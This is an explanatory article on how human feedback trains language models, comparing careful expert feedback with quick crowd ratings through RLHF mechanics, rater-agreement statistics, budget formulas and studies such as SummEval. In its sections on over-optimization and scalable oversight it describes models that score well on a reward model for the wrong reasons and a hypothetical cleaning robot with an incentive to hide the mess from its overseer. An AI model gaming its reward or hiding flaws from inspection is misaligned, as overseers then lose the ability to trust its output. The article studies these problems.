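# Deep Feedback from Few Overseers versus Shallow Feedback from Many

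## What are deep and shallow feedback, and how do they shape a model?

A large language model first learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. This training alone does not make it a good assistant, because the model may continue a question with more questions or with a fluent falsehood of the kind common on the web. Developers therefore add a training stage in which people judge the model's outputs and those judgments steer what it produces. An overseer is anyone whose judgments are used this way, and a rater is an overseer who labels items in a structured task.

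Overseers' judgments come in two broad styles. Shallow feedback is quick and simple in format, such as a choice between two answers, a star rating or a thumbs-up. Deep feedback takes a lot of time or expertise per item, and often arrives as a critique, an edit or a dialogue. A developer with a fixed budget can buy a lot of shallow feedback, a little deep feedback, or a mix. It is not obvious which makes the better model, because careful judgments catch more errors, while quick ones cover more situations and can come from more people.

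### From judgments to behavior

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn human judgments into model behavior. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and called the result InstructGPT.

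InstructGPT's training had three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's outputs from best to worst, and the developers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person labeled anything in that last step. People are too slow to score every output during training, so they judge a sample and the reward model extrapolates from it.

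The reward model gives each output a single number. To fit those numbers to people's choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It makes the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depend only on the gap between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

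Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the reward model. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks A in the example, the penalty is 0.31 and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and training pushes the scores toward each other 2.7 times as strongly.

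The formula treats raters' mistakes as noise that vanishes when one output is much better than the other, but real raters make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. The formula also puts every rater on one scale, so it treats two groups with opposite tastes as a single undecided group.

A reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and training hard against it produces outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. This is called over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) demonstrated it with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, some much harder than others against the same reward model, and asked labelers to compare the results with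 human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. They also found that their reward models favored longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

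The usual brake is a penalty for straying from the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, training then maximizes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where each $\pi$ is the probability that the model in question gives to the output, and $\beta$ sets how much straying costs.

More feedback also helps, within limits. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large reward model in place of human raters because real labels would have cost too much. When they generated many answers and kept the one that scored best, true quality followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ measures the distance from the starting model and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one above). The curve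 rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Beyond that, more comparisons improved results and reduced over-optimization.

The newest paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), showed that those gains come slowly. The achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 22%. The distance that training can safely move the model also grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The labels in this study, too, came from a large reward model, and its theory treats labeling mistakes as independent. Human raters often make the same mistake, and more labels of the same kind don't correct it.

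### What "deep" bundles together

Depth is not a single quantity. At least five things vary under that name, and they can vary separately.

| Dimension | Shallow end | Deep end |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Anyone who can read the answer | A specialist in its subject |
| Time per item | Seconds | Hours |
| Tools | None | Search, source documents, running the code, an AI assistant |
| Richness of the answer | One click | Marked errors, edits, a written critique |
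| Interaction | A single verdict | Exchanges with the model, the researchers or other raters |

The number of distinct raters is a sixth dimension, and it is easy to confuse with the amount of data. Forty people can produce tens of thousands of comparisons. Having them label more items covers more situations, but it doesn't add points of view the way recruiting more people does. The number of raters also differs from the number of labels per item. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, but most comparisons had only one labeler because of cost.

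Real projects sit at different points on each scale. In the 2017 experiments, contractors without special expertise watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. This feedback was shallow on nearly every scale, yet a single task needed at most about five hours of human time. Stiennon and colleagues also hired non-specialists to choose between two outputs, but their labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, and they could argue over hard cases in a shared chat room. So when a study reports that experts beat crowdworkers, the difference may come partly from the experts having more time or a search engine.

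### One answer, three kinds of feedback

Suppose a user who takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The chatbot answers that it is perfectly safe, gives the usual dose and suggests taking it with food. But ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and strain the kidneys, especially in people who also take a diuretic.

The user finds the answer clear and clicks thumbs-up. The click gives the developer one bit of information, a yes rather than a no, so the developer cannot tell whether the user liked the facts, the tone or the speed.

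A rater sees the same answer beside a second one that advises checking with a pharmacist first, and picks the original because it seems more direct. This choice is again one bit, but it compares two answers to the same question, so a generous rater and a harsh one can make the same choice. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, notes that rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores, and that neither captures in detail what is wrong with an output.

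A clinical pharmacist then writes a two-page critique. She identifies the false sentence, explains the interaction, names the patients most at risk, lists the questions the model should have asked, confirms that the advice about food was fine, and offers a corrected answer. A developer could train the model on the corrected answer or write a general rule about drug interactions.

Here the thumbs-up and the choice both pushed the model the wrong way because the people giving them lacked expertise. Even a bare thumbs-down from a pharmacist would have pushed it the right way, but the developer would have needed a richer format to learn the reason.

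Some feedback formats carry more information than a click but less than a critique. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but there are only 362,880 ways to order nine things, so the ranking holds at most 18.5 bits and the comparisons overlap heavily. Because of this overlap, Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfitted when they shuffled the comparisons together as if they were separate data points.

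Some of the feedback raters give may also never reach the model. Anthropic's raters in 2022 recorded how strongly they preferred one answer, but, according to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the developers used that information only to drop the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. The standard pipeline can't use written critiques at all, however detailed. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to use them, in which a language model rewrites its output in response to the critique and the developers train on the rewrite.

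### Early labeling programs, 2020 to 2023

The first large efforts to collect human feedback for language models relied on small, closely managed teams. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers paid training that explained the researchers' own choices, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and held office hours and occasional video calls. The training set of 64,832 comparisons took thousands of labeler hours. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries.

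InstructGPT also relied on a small group of about 40 screened contractors. Ouyang and colleagues kept the group small to allow "high-bandwidth communication" with people who did the work full time. They acknowledged that the model learned the preferences of these labelers and of the researchers who wrote their instructions, a group that does not represent the model's users.

Meta favored volume, collecting 1,418,091 comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), about 22 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues. Raters chose between two answers and marked their choice on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches because each improved version of the model wrote answers unlike those the reward model had been trained on. The reward model's accuracy was still rising with more data when the project ended, but it depended heavily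 on how clear the choice was. On helpfulness, the reward model matched raters on 81% of the "significantly better" pairs and 55% of the "negligibly better/unsure" pairs, hardly above the 50% expected by chance. Stiennon and colleagues had found that such low-confidence labels were less useful but still worth keeping.

For written example answers, by contrast, the same Meta team set aside millions of examples from outside sources, used 27,540 of its own, and saw better results.

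In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples, 750 from community forums and 250 written or picked by hand, without a reward model. Crowdworkers judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The paper's proposed explanation, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in the first stage of training, so later training mostly teaches a style. LIMA's 1,000 examples were answers to imitate, so the study did not test a thousand careful ratings against a million quick ones, though people often cite it as proof that quality beats quantity in feedback. The evidence for its success also came from quick pairwise choices.

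Since then, developers have handed many quick judgments to AI graders, which are language models that score outputs in place of people. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists one dataset of about a million AI-generated preferences. Spending on human judgment has shifted toward specialists. LIMA's hypothesis has held up better for style than for reasoning, according to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025).

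### Judging the judges

The value of a set of ratings depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently raters, or repeated ratings, agree. Validity is whether the ratings measure the quality the developer cares about. Stiennon and colleagues managed their labelers closely because an earlier project had failed on validity. Its labelers approved of summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor.

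Raw agreement makes raters look better than they are, since two people choosing at random between two answers still agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Labelers in the summarization project agreed with each other 72% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.44. Alpha applies the same kind of correction to disagreement, and it copes with any number of raters, missing labels and graded scales. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level.

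When enough labelers judged the same comparison, taking the most common answer of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one set of comparisons, but about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed. Some of that increase surely came from catching errors in discussion, but some may have come from conformity, and the agreement rate can't be used to separate the two. Most comparisons in the project still got a single label because the team preferred more comparisons to more reliable labels.

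### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

The trade-off between careful and quick judgment predates RLHF for language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, its reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the robot must learn from quicker signals, such as whether the user seems pleased at first sight. But a robot that learns only from first impressions has an incentive to hide the mess. The paper called this problem scalable oversight and suggested combining a few detailed evaluations with frequent quick ones, so that the system learns when the quick signal is trustworthy.

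Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, keep to this reading, in which the task is to make good supervision cheaper. Others, including Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focus on the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A larger budget solves the first problem, but the second would remain even with unlimited money.

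Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way to study the second problem before it fully arises. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any oversight technique they like but no help from the experts, who only check the result at the end. The design needs a real gap between the two groups. Bowman and colleagues' first experiment used exam and reading questions with known answers in place of experts. They excluded one participant per task who, unaided, did far better than the rest and also beat the model.

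Researchers still use sandwiching; *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people without programming expertise who direct an AI system to build software. The supply of experts limits the method. Alignment researcher Jan Leike said in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that sandwiching means paying someone more expert for better labels, and that at some point nobody more expert will be available.

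## Can many weak judgments add up to a good one?

A developer who can't find better raters can still use more of the ones available. If each rater is right somewhat more often than not, their combined judgment may be right far more often. The gain depends on whether the raters make the same mistakes, and on what else the developer could have bought with the money.

### Majority votes

Suppose five raters choose between two answers, and each has a 70% chance of picking the better one. The majority is right when at least three of them are. If their mistakes are independent, so that one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely, the chance of that is

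$$\binom{5}{3}(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

Fifteen such raters reach 95%. But when raters are wrong more often than right, voting lowers accuracy. Five raters who are each right 45% of the time reach about 41% together, and fifteen reach 35%.

An average accuracy can hide both effects. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which contain a trap. Their overall accuracy is 70%. Taking the majority of five votes raises accuracy on the ordinary questions to 94% and lowers it on the traps to 16%. The panel then gets 79% right overall, compared with 84% if each rater were 70% accurate on every question, and adding more raters would never raise that 79% to 81%. In *Don’t Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) note that in the extreme case, where everyone gets the same questions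 right and the same questions wrong, voting has no benefit. The chatbot's confident answer about ibuprofen is a trap because most users would approve of it for the same reason.

### Shared errors

The same limit applies to averages of scores. Variance measures how widely a quantity scatters around its mean. Say each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two raters correlate at $r$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The sum of $k$ errors then contains $k$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

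$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

Adding raters shrinks only the part divided by $k$. At a correlation of 0.2, five raters bring the variance down to 36% of a single rater's and twenty bring it down to 24%, but even a thousand leave it just above 20%. In general, $k$ correlated raters are equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)r)$ independent ones, which never exceeds $1/r$. Recruiting raters who are less alike can therefore help. Five raters whose errors correlate at 0.1 give a more precise average than twenty equally accurate raters whose errors correlate at 0.3.

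Experts share errors too. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience in A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which does better. They tried to pick the winners of 50 past tests with statistically significant results. The original page had won half of these tests. Individually, the practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Their most confident predictions did no better, at 49.3%.

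Fifteen people guessing independently would also have scored about half, but they would rarely have agreed beyond chance. These practitioners agreed at a kappa of 0.53. Dooskin attributes the agreement to shared folk wisdom about what a winning page looks like, which had little to do with what won. Their votes correlated at 0.54, so the panel of 15 was equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts.

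High agreement isn't bad in itself, since competent raters agree largely because they are right. Dooskin could tell shared error from shared knowledge only by comparing the votes with the test results. The paper comes from a company that sells AI predictions of such tests, and 50 tests are too few to rule out slight skill among the practitioners. These limitations cast less doubt on the finding that the practitioners strongly agreed.

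AI graders had the same weakness. Dooskin showed screenshots from real tests to Google's Gemini models, collected their votes in panels of 16, and found each panel worth between 1.9 and 2.6 independent votes. Two different Gemini models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but each agreed with the actual results at only about 0.2. Mixing the two models in one panel made little difference.

### Dividing a budget between items and ratings

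The money for a second opinion on one answer could instead buy a first opinion on another. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a chatbot's average quality over all the questions that users might ask. Two kinds of variance make the estimate uncertain. Item variance, $V_i$, is how much the true quality of the answers differs from question to question. Rater variance, $V_r$, is how much ratings of the same answer scatter. With $n$ answers and $k$ independent ratings of each, the average score has variance

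$$\frac{V_i}{n} + \frac{V_r}{nk}$$

Each new answer costs $c$ to obtain and each rating costs $m$, so a budget $B$ pays for $n = B/(c + mk)$ answers. Substituting this for $n$ turns the variance into

$$\frac{(c + mk)(V_i + V_r/k)}{B}$$

When multiplied out, the top contains two terms that depend on $k$. One, $mV_ik$, grows with more ratings per answer, and the other, $cV_r/k$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the best number of ratings per answer:

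$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_r\,c}{V_i\,m}}$$

Suppose a new question and answer cost \$4 to prepare, a quick rating costs 50 cents, the rater variance is 2 and the item variance is 1. The formula then gives $\sqrt{(2 \times 4)/(1 \times 0.5)} = 4$ ratings per answer. With \$6,000 to spend, the options compare as follows, where the standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average.

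| Ratings per answer | Answers the budget buys | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,333 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 750 | 0.041 |
| 16 | 500 | 0.047 |

Halving or doubling the best number of ratings per answer raises the standard error by only 5%. Prices matter more. If the developer can take questions from usage logs at 10 cents each, the formula gives 0.6, which rounds up to one. If each rating takes a specialist an hour and costs \$100, it gives 0.3, so again one. Several expensive reviews of the same item make sense when the item is expensive too. With the same variances, a software project that costs \$2,000 to produce would justify about six \$100 reviews.

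### Why very small panels are risky

The formula assumes that every rating comes from a new person. In practice the same raters label many items and bring their habits to all of them. One is lenient, another likes long answers. To account for this, split the rater variance into personal bias, $V_b$, and the remaining noise, $V_e$. If $R$ raters share the work equally, the variance of the average score becomes

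$$\frac{V_i}{n} + \frac{V_e}{nk} + \frac{V_b}{R}$$

Only adding more distinct raters shrinks the last term. If personal bias accounts for 0.1 out of the rater variance of 2 in the example above, and five people do all 4,000 ratings, the standard error rises from 0.039 to 0.147. Even a million answers would leave it above 0.14. Dividing the 4,000 ratings among 40 raters lowers it to 0.063. A few specialists may therefore judge each answer carefully and still give a poor estimate of what specialists in general would think.

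Rater bias affects comparisons between systems less. If the same people rate both systems, a harsh rater lowers both scores and the difference between them remains. But a rater's dislike of one system's style doesn't cancel out.

### Ranking systems

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied the choice between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 English documents, and a formula turned the errors into scores. The study compared 13 to 15 systems in each language, and three translators rated every output. The researchers then simulated thousands of smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often repeating a study would preserve the direction of every significant difference it had found between systems.

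With the total number of ratings fixed, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. The raters' expertise and method stayed the same, so the result isolates the effect of spreading ratings over more documents.

Agreement between the translators helps explain this. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and runs from 1 for the same order to -1 for the reverse. For German, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average tau of 0.40 on a single document and 0.69 across all the documents both had rated. For Chinese, tau rose from 0.29 to 0.85. Much of the disagreement on single documents averaged out across documents, even though each ranking used only one translator's ratings.

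Assigning the work well mattered at least as much. When one translator rated every system's version of a document, the stability of the rankings roughly doubled for German compared with assigning outputs freely, because each translator's habits then affected all the systems alike. Riley and colleagues also tried rescaling each translator's scores to the same average and spread, which helped most when the assignment was poor. They tested no more than two ratings per item. A ranking can also be stable but wrong if the translators share a bias.

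Dorner and Hardt reached the same recommendation mathematically. They considered a developer who has a fixed number of error-prone labels and wants to know which of two classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) is more accurate. They proved that, with two categories and enough labels, the developer is most likely to pick the better classifier by putting a single label on as many items as possible.

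The earlier example of five raters gives a rough version of the argument. When labels are right with probability $q$, the expected gap between the classifiers' measured accuracies is $2q - 1$ times the true gap. Single labels that are right 70% of the time therefore preserve 40% of the gap, while majority votes of five, which are right 84% of the time, preserve 67%, or about 1.7 times as much. But using the same number of labels to cover five times as many items cuts the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, which more than makes up for the smaller gap. This comparison suggests the result but doesn't prove it. The full proof is much longer and covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also calculated exact results for nearly five billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets, and single labels were best in all of them.

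Their theorem needs labels that are right more often than not, new items that cost almost nothing, and labeling errors that don't favor the worse classifier. The errors could favor the worse classifier if, for example, it was trained on part of the test set and learned the labels' mistakes. Labeling more items once each would then make the developer more confident in the wrong classifier, whereas taking a majority vote on each item could correct the result. Training a language model on the preferences of the same raters who later test it might cause a similar problem, and voting wouldn't help where most of those raters share the mistake.

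### Training a model

For training, the evidence is more mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues in which repeated labels beat new examples for some decision trees (a simple kind of classifier) when the labels were very noisy. Chen, Yu and Bowman found the opposite in 2021 for language models under realistic noise. In *Quantity vs Quality* (2022), Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller inserted errors at controlled rates into a standard set of handwritten digits. The more errors there were, the more it helped to relabel old examples instead of adding new ones.

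A developer who collects several labels must also decide whether to merge them before training. A majority vote turns a 3-2 split and a 5-0 split into the same label, even though the 3-2 split suggests a closer call. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) showed that training on every individual label gives better results if the model correctly describes how raters produce their labels. If it doesn't, majority votes are the safer choice. In RLHF, that description is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which fits real raters imperfectly, so the choice depends partly on how badly it fits.

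All of this assumes labels of one kind. The trade-off changes again when a developer can mix cheap labels with careful ones.

### Measuring a spread of opinion

Developers sometimes want to know how opinion divides on each item, since disagreement about, say, whether a reply is offensive may reflect people's values. They can learn almost nothing about this from one rating per item. If 40% of people would call a joke offensive, an estimate based on one rater will be either 0% or 100%. With ten raters, the standard error is 15 percentage points, and with a hundred it is 5.

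Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated tests of this kind. They fitted statistical models to real ratings of offensive and toxic posts, generated ratings from two imaginary AI models, one slightly worse than the other, and checked how reliably a test could tell them apart. The best balance between items and ratings per item depended on how the test scored the models. When it averaged the distance between each model's mean rating and the human mean, more ratings per item helped more than more items, and as many as 100 per item could be worthwhile. When it only counted the items on which each model was closer to the human mean, more items helped more. A small error in an item's mean changes the distance directly but often doesn't change which model is closer.

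These simulations treated each rating as if a new person had given it. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption. Their main dataset, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. They drew new samples from it, scrambled 30% of one simulated model's responses, and looked for the smallest test that could detect the change.

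When the researchers ignored which rater gave which rating, the best design for the distance measure used 40 ratings per conversation. When they kept the same raters across conversations, it used 100, the most they tried. The bias term explains why the number rose rather than fell. If the same people rate every conversation, their habits don't average out across conversations, so only adding more people can help. On a second dataset, of social media comments, the best number for the same measure rose from 9 to 20. For accuracy against the majority label on those comments, one rating per comment was best in both cases, although the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500.

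The winning DICES design used 1,000 ratings on only ten conversations. That may be enough to detect randomly scrambled responses, but a real safety test of ten conversations would miss most of the ways a chatbot can go wrong.

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) also studied the spread of opinion in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, but their results favor collecting few labels per item. They used recorded dialogues in which three people had labeled the emotion in each utterance. To measure how much an extra label helps, they hid one person's label and predicted it from the others. On one dataset, revealing one other label raised the typical probability the forecast gave the hidden label by 79%, and revealing the second raised it by a further 25%. On the dataset with the weakest effect, the gains were 20% and 7%.

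Wen and colleagues then compared ways of allocating a limited number of labels when the task was to predict how all three people would label the next utterance. Spreading the labels evenly beat putting three on some utterances and none on the rest in all 15 combinations of dataset and number of labels, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. They also tried to predict which utterances would benefit most from extra labels. Allocating labels this way beat spreading them evenly on two datasets but not on the third.

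The conflict with Pandita and colleagues comes largely from what each team counted. Wen and colleagues needed a forecast for every utterance, including those with no labels, so skipping any would hurt their results. Pandita and colleagues scored only the items they chose to test, so leaving out the other conversations didn't affect their score.

### Smarter ways to pool

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene published the standard alternative in 1979. It estimates each rater's reliability from the ratings themselves, without an answer key:

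1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the right answer to each item.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing that rater's labels with the current guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

If a question has two possible answers and a rater is right with probability $p$ whichever one is correct, the appropriate weight for that rater's vote is $\log(p/(1-p))$. A rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, but not six. Someone who guesses at random gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets negative weight. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) compared this kind of method with majority voting on photographs whose labels contained artificial errors. The weighted method took much longer to run but often left fewer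 wrong labels.

The method still assumes that raters err independently given the right answer, and shared errors can lead it to give more weight to the wrong raters. Suppose a pharmacist and four laypeople judge 100 answers about medicines. On the 30 that overlook a dangerous interaction, all four laypeople approve and the pharmacist objects. On the rest, everyone agrees. The method would estimate the pharmacist's error rate at 30% and the laypeople's near zero, and would discount the only rater who noticed the interactions. Including some questions whose correct answers are already known would expose the problem, but someone with the pharmacist's knowledge has to supply them.

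Developers can also save labels by moving on from an item when the first few raters agree, since another vote is unlikely to change the result. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested a rule that stops collecting labels for an image once confidence in its label passes a threshold. In simulations with 15,000 labels, the rule covered roughly 23% to 50% more images on the same budget.

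Sophisticated methods of combining ratings help more when each rating contains more information. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They then used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict how the other 19 had answered. One method averaged the answers and shifted the result toward the overall pattern. The other was a neural network trained on earlier questions. To predict equally well, the network needed about 54% fewer people than averaging on the 11-point scale and about 44% fewer on a 5-point scale. When the researchers reduced the answers to two options, the advantage nearly disappeared, with the network needing 17 people and averaging needing 18.

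Averaging discards useful information. To estimate what share of people would answer 2 or lower, it counts only how many raters did so, which treats a 3 and a 5 the same. But a 3 from a usually harsh rater suggests that others will answer higher, and a trained network can learn to use that.

Kagrecha and colleagues think the same approach could make RLHF cheaper, since developers often discard most of what raters record about the strength of their preferences. In a version of the experiment closer to reward-model training, the network needed 29% fewer people on the 5-point scale. After counting the extra ratings needed to train the network, the researchers estimated a saving of 20% for a project with 10,000 items and 20 ratings of each. But most RLHF projects collect one rating per comparison, so they have nothing to pool. Every person in this study also answered every question, which let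 the network learn each one's habits. Large labeling projects divide the work among many people, and Kagrecha and colleagues expect that a network would then need more training data, as well as information about the items and the raters.

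## Do a few experts judge better than many crowdworkers?

Pooling makes a panel's ratings more precise, but it can't show whether a different kind of panel would have reached other conclusions. Researchers test this by having two groups judge the same material. The groups agree almost perfectly in some comparisons, and their ratings are unrelated in others. Expertise explains only part of this variation, because the two groups' procedures often differ too.

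### The same summaries, two unrelated sets of scores

In *SummEval* (2020), Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues compared 16 AI systems that summarize news. Each system summarized the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences form an organized whole), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence reads well) and relevance (whether the summary keeps what matters). The experts had all written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in a student thesis. The crowdworkers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where each had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks. They earned about \$12 an hour. Both groups worked from the same instructions.

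The two panels' average scores were almost uncorrelated. Three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace show how they differed. The experts gave an accurate, well-written summary 5.0 on every quality, while the crowd gave it between 3.4 and 3.8. Another summary claimed that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 3.4. A third contained the words "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and full marks for consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency.

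Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used these ratings to study what happens when a developer checks an AI grader against human scores. The grader, a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, scored all 1,600 summaries on the same four qualities. The table gives the correlations.

| Quality | AI grader and experts | AI grader and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
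|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

On average the grader's correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. A developer with only the crowd ratings would have rejected a grader that looked decent when judged by the expert ratings. A better model wouldn't have changed that decision. As Narayanan moved from the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.06.

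The last column rules out the easy explanation that the crowdworkers clicked at random. Any one of them predicted the others' scores quite well.

### Why reliability does not establish validity

The usual check on a panel is its reliability. If $R_1$ is the correlation between two single raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

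For coherence, $R_1$ was 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.56 among the experts. The formula gives a reliability of 0.83 for the five crowdworkers together and 0.79 for the three experts together, so the crowdworker panel was slightly more reliable. Both values are above 0.75, a threshold that medical and psychological research often uses for strong reliability, according to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics.

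Noise in a panel's average score also limits how well any grader can match it, capping the correlation at the square root of the average's reliability, $\sqrt{R_k}$. For the crowd's coherence scores, this cap is 0.91. Researchers sometimes divide the observed correlation by the cap to correct for noise, but here that only raises it from 0.030 to 0.033.

These statistics don't show what the scores are consistent about. Narayanan measured how much of the variance in the scores was explained by which system wrote the summary. With 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, the expected share for random scores is 15/1,599, or 0.9%. The share was between 18% and 34% for the experts' scores, depending on the quality being rated, and between 0.6% and 1.2% for the crowd's, which is what random scores would give. SummEval is meant for comparing systems, but the crowd's scores contained no detectable information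 about which system was better.

The article a summary came from accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' scores, more than the roughly 6% expected by chance. That leaves much of the crowdworkers' agreement unexplained. They agreed about individual summaries in a way that matched neither the differences between systems nor the experts' scores.

Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression spreads to all four scores. If that were the main cause, the crowd's overall average should still follow the experts', but Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07. Summary length didn't explain the crowd's scores either. A clerical mistake is another possible explanation. If someone had attached each set of five crowd scores to the wrong summary of the same article, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other but with nobody else. Narayanan's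 checks on the data couldn't have caught this, because swapping whole sets of scores leaves the agreement within each set unchanged.

The gap between reliability and validity is especially wide for language models. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a model rated the same texts in five runs, and the runs agreed at above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. As with Dooskin's AI graders, such agreement doesn't show that the scores are right.

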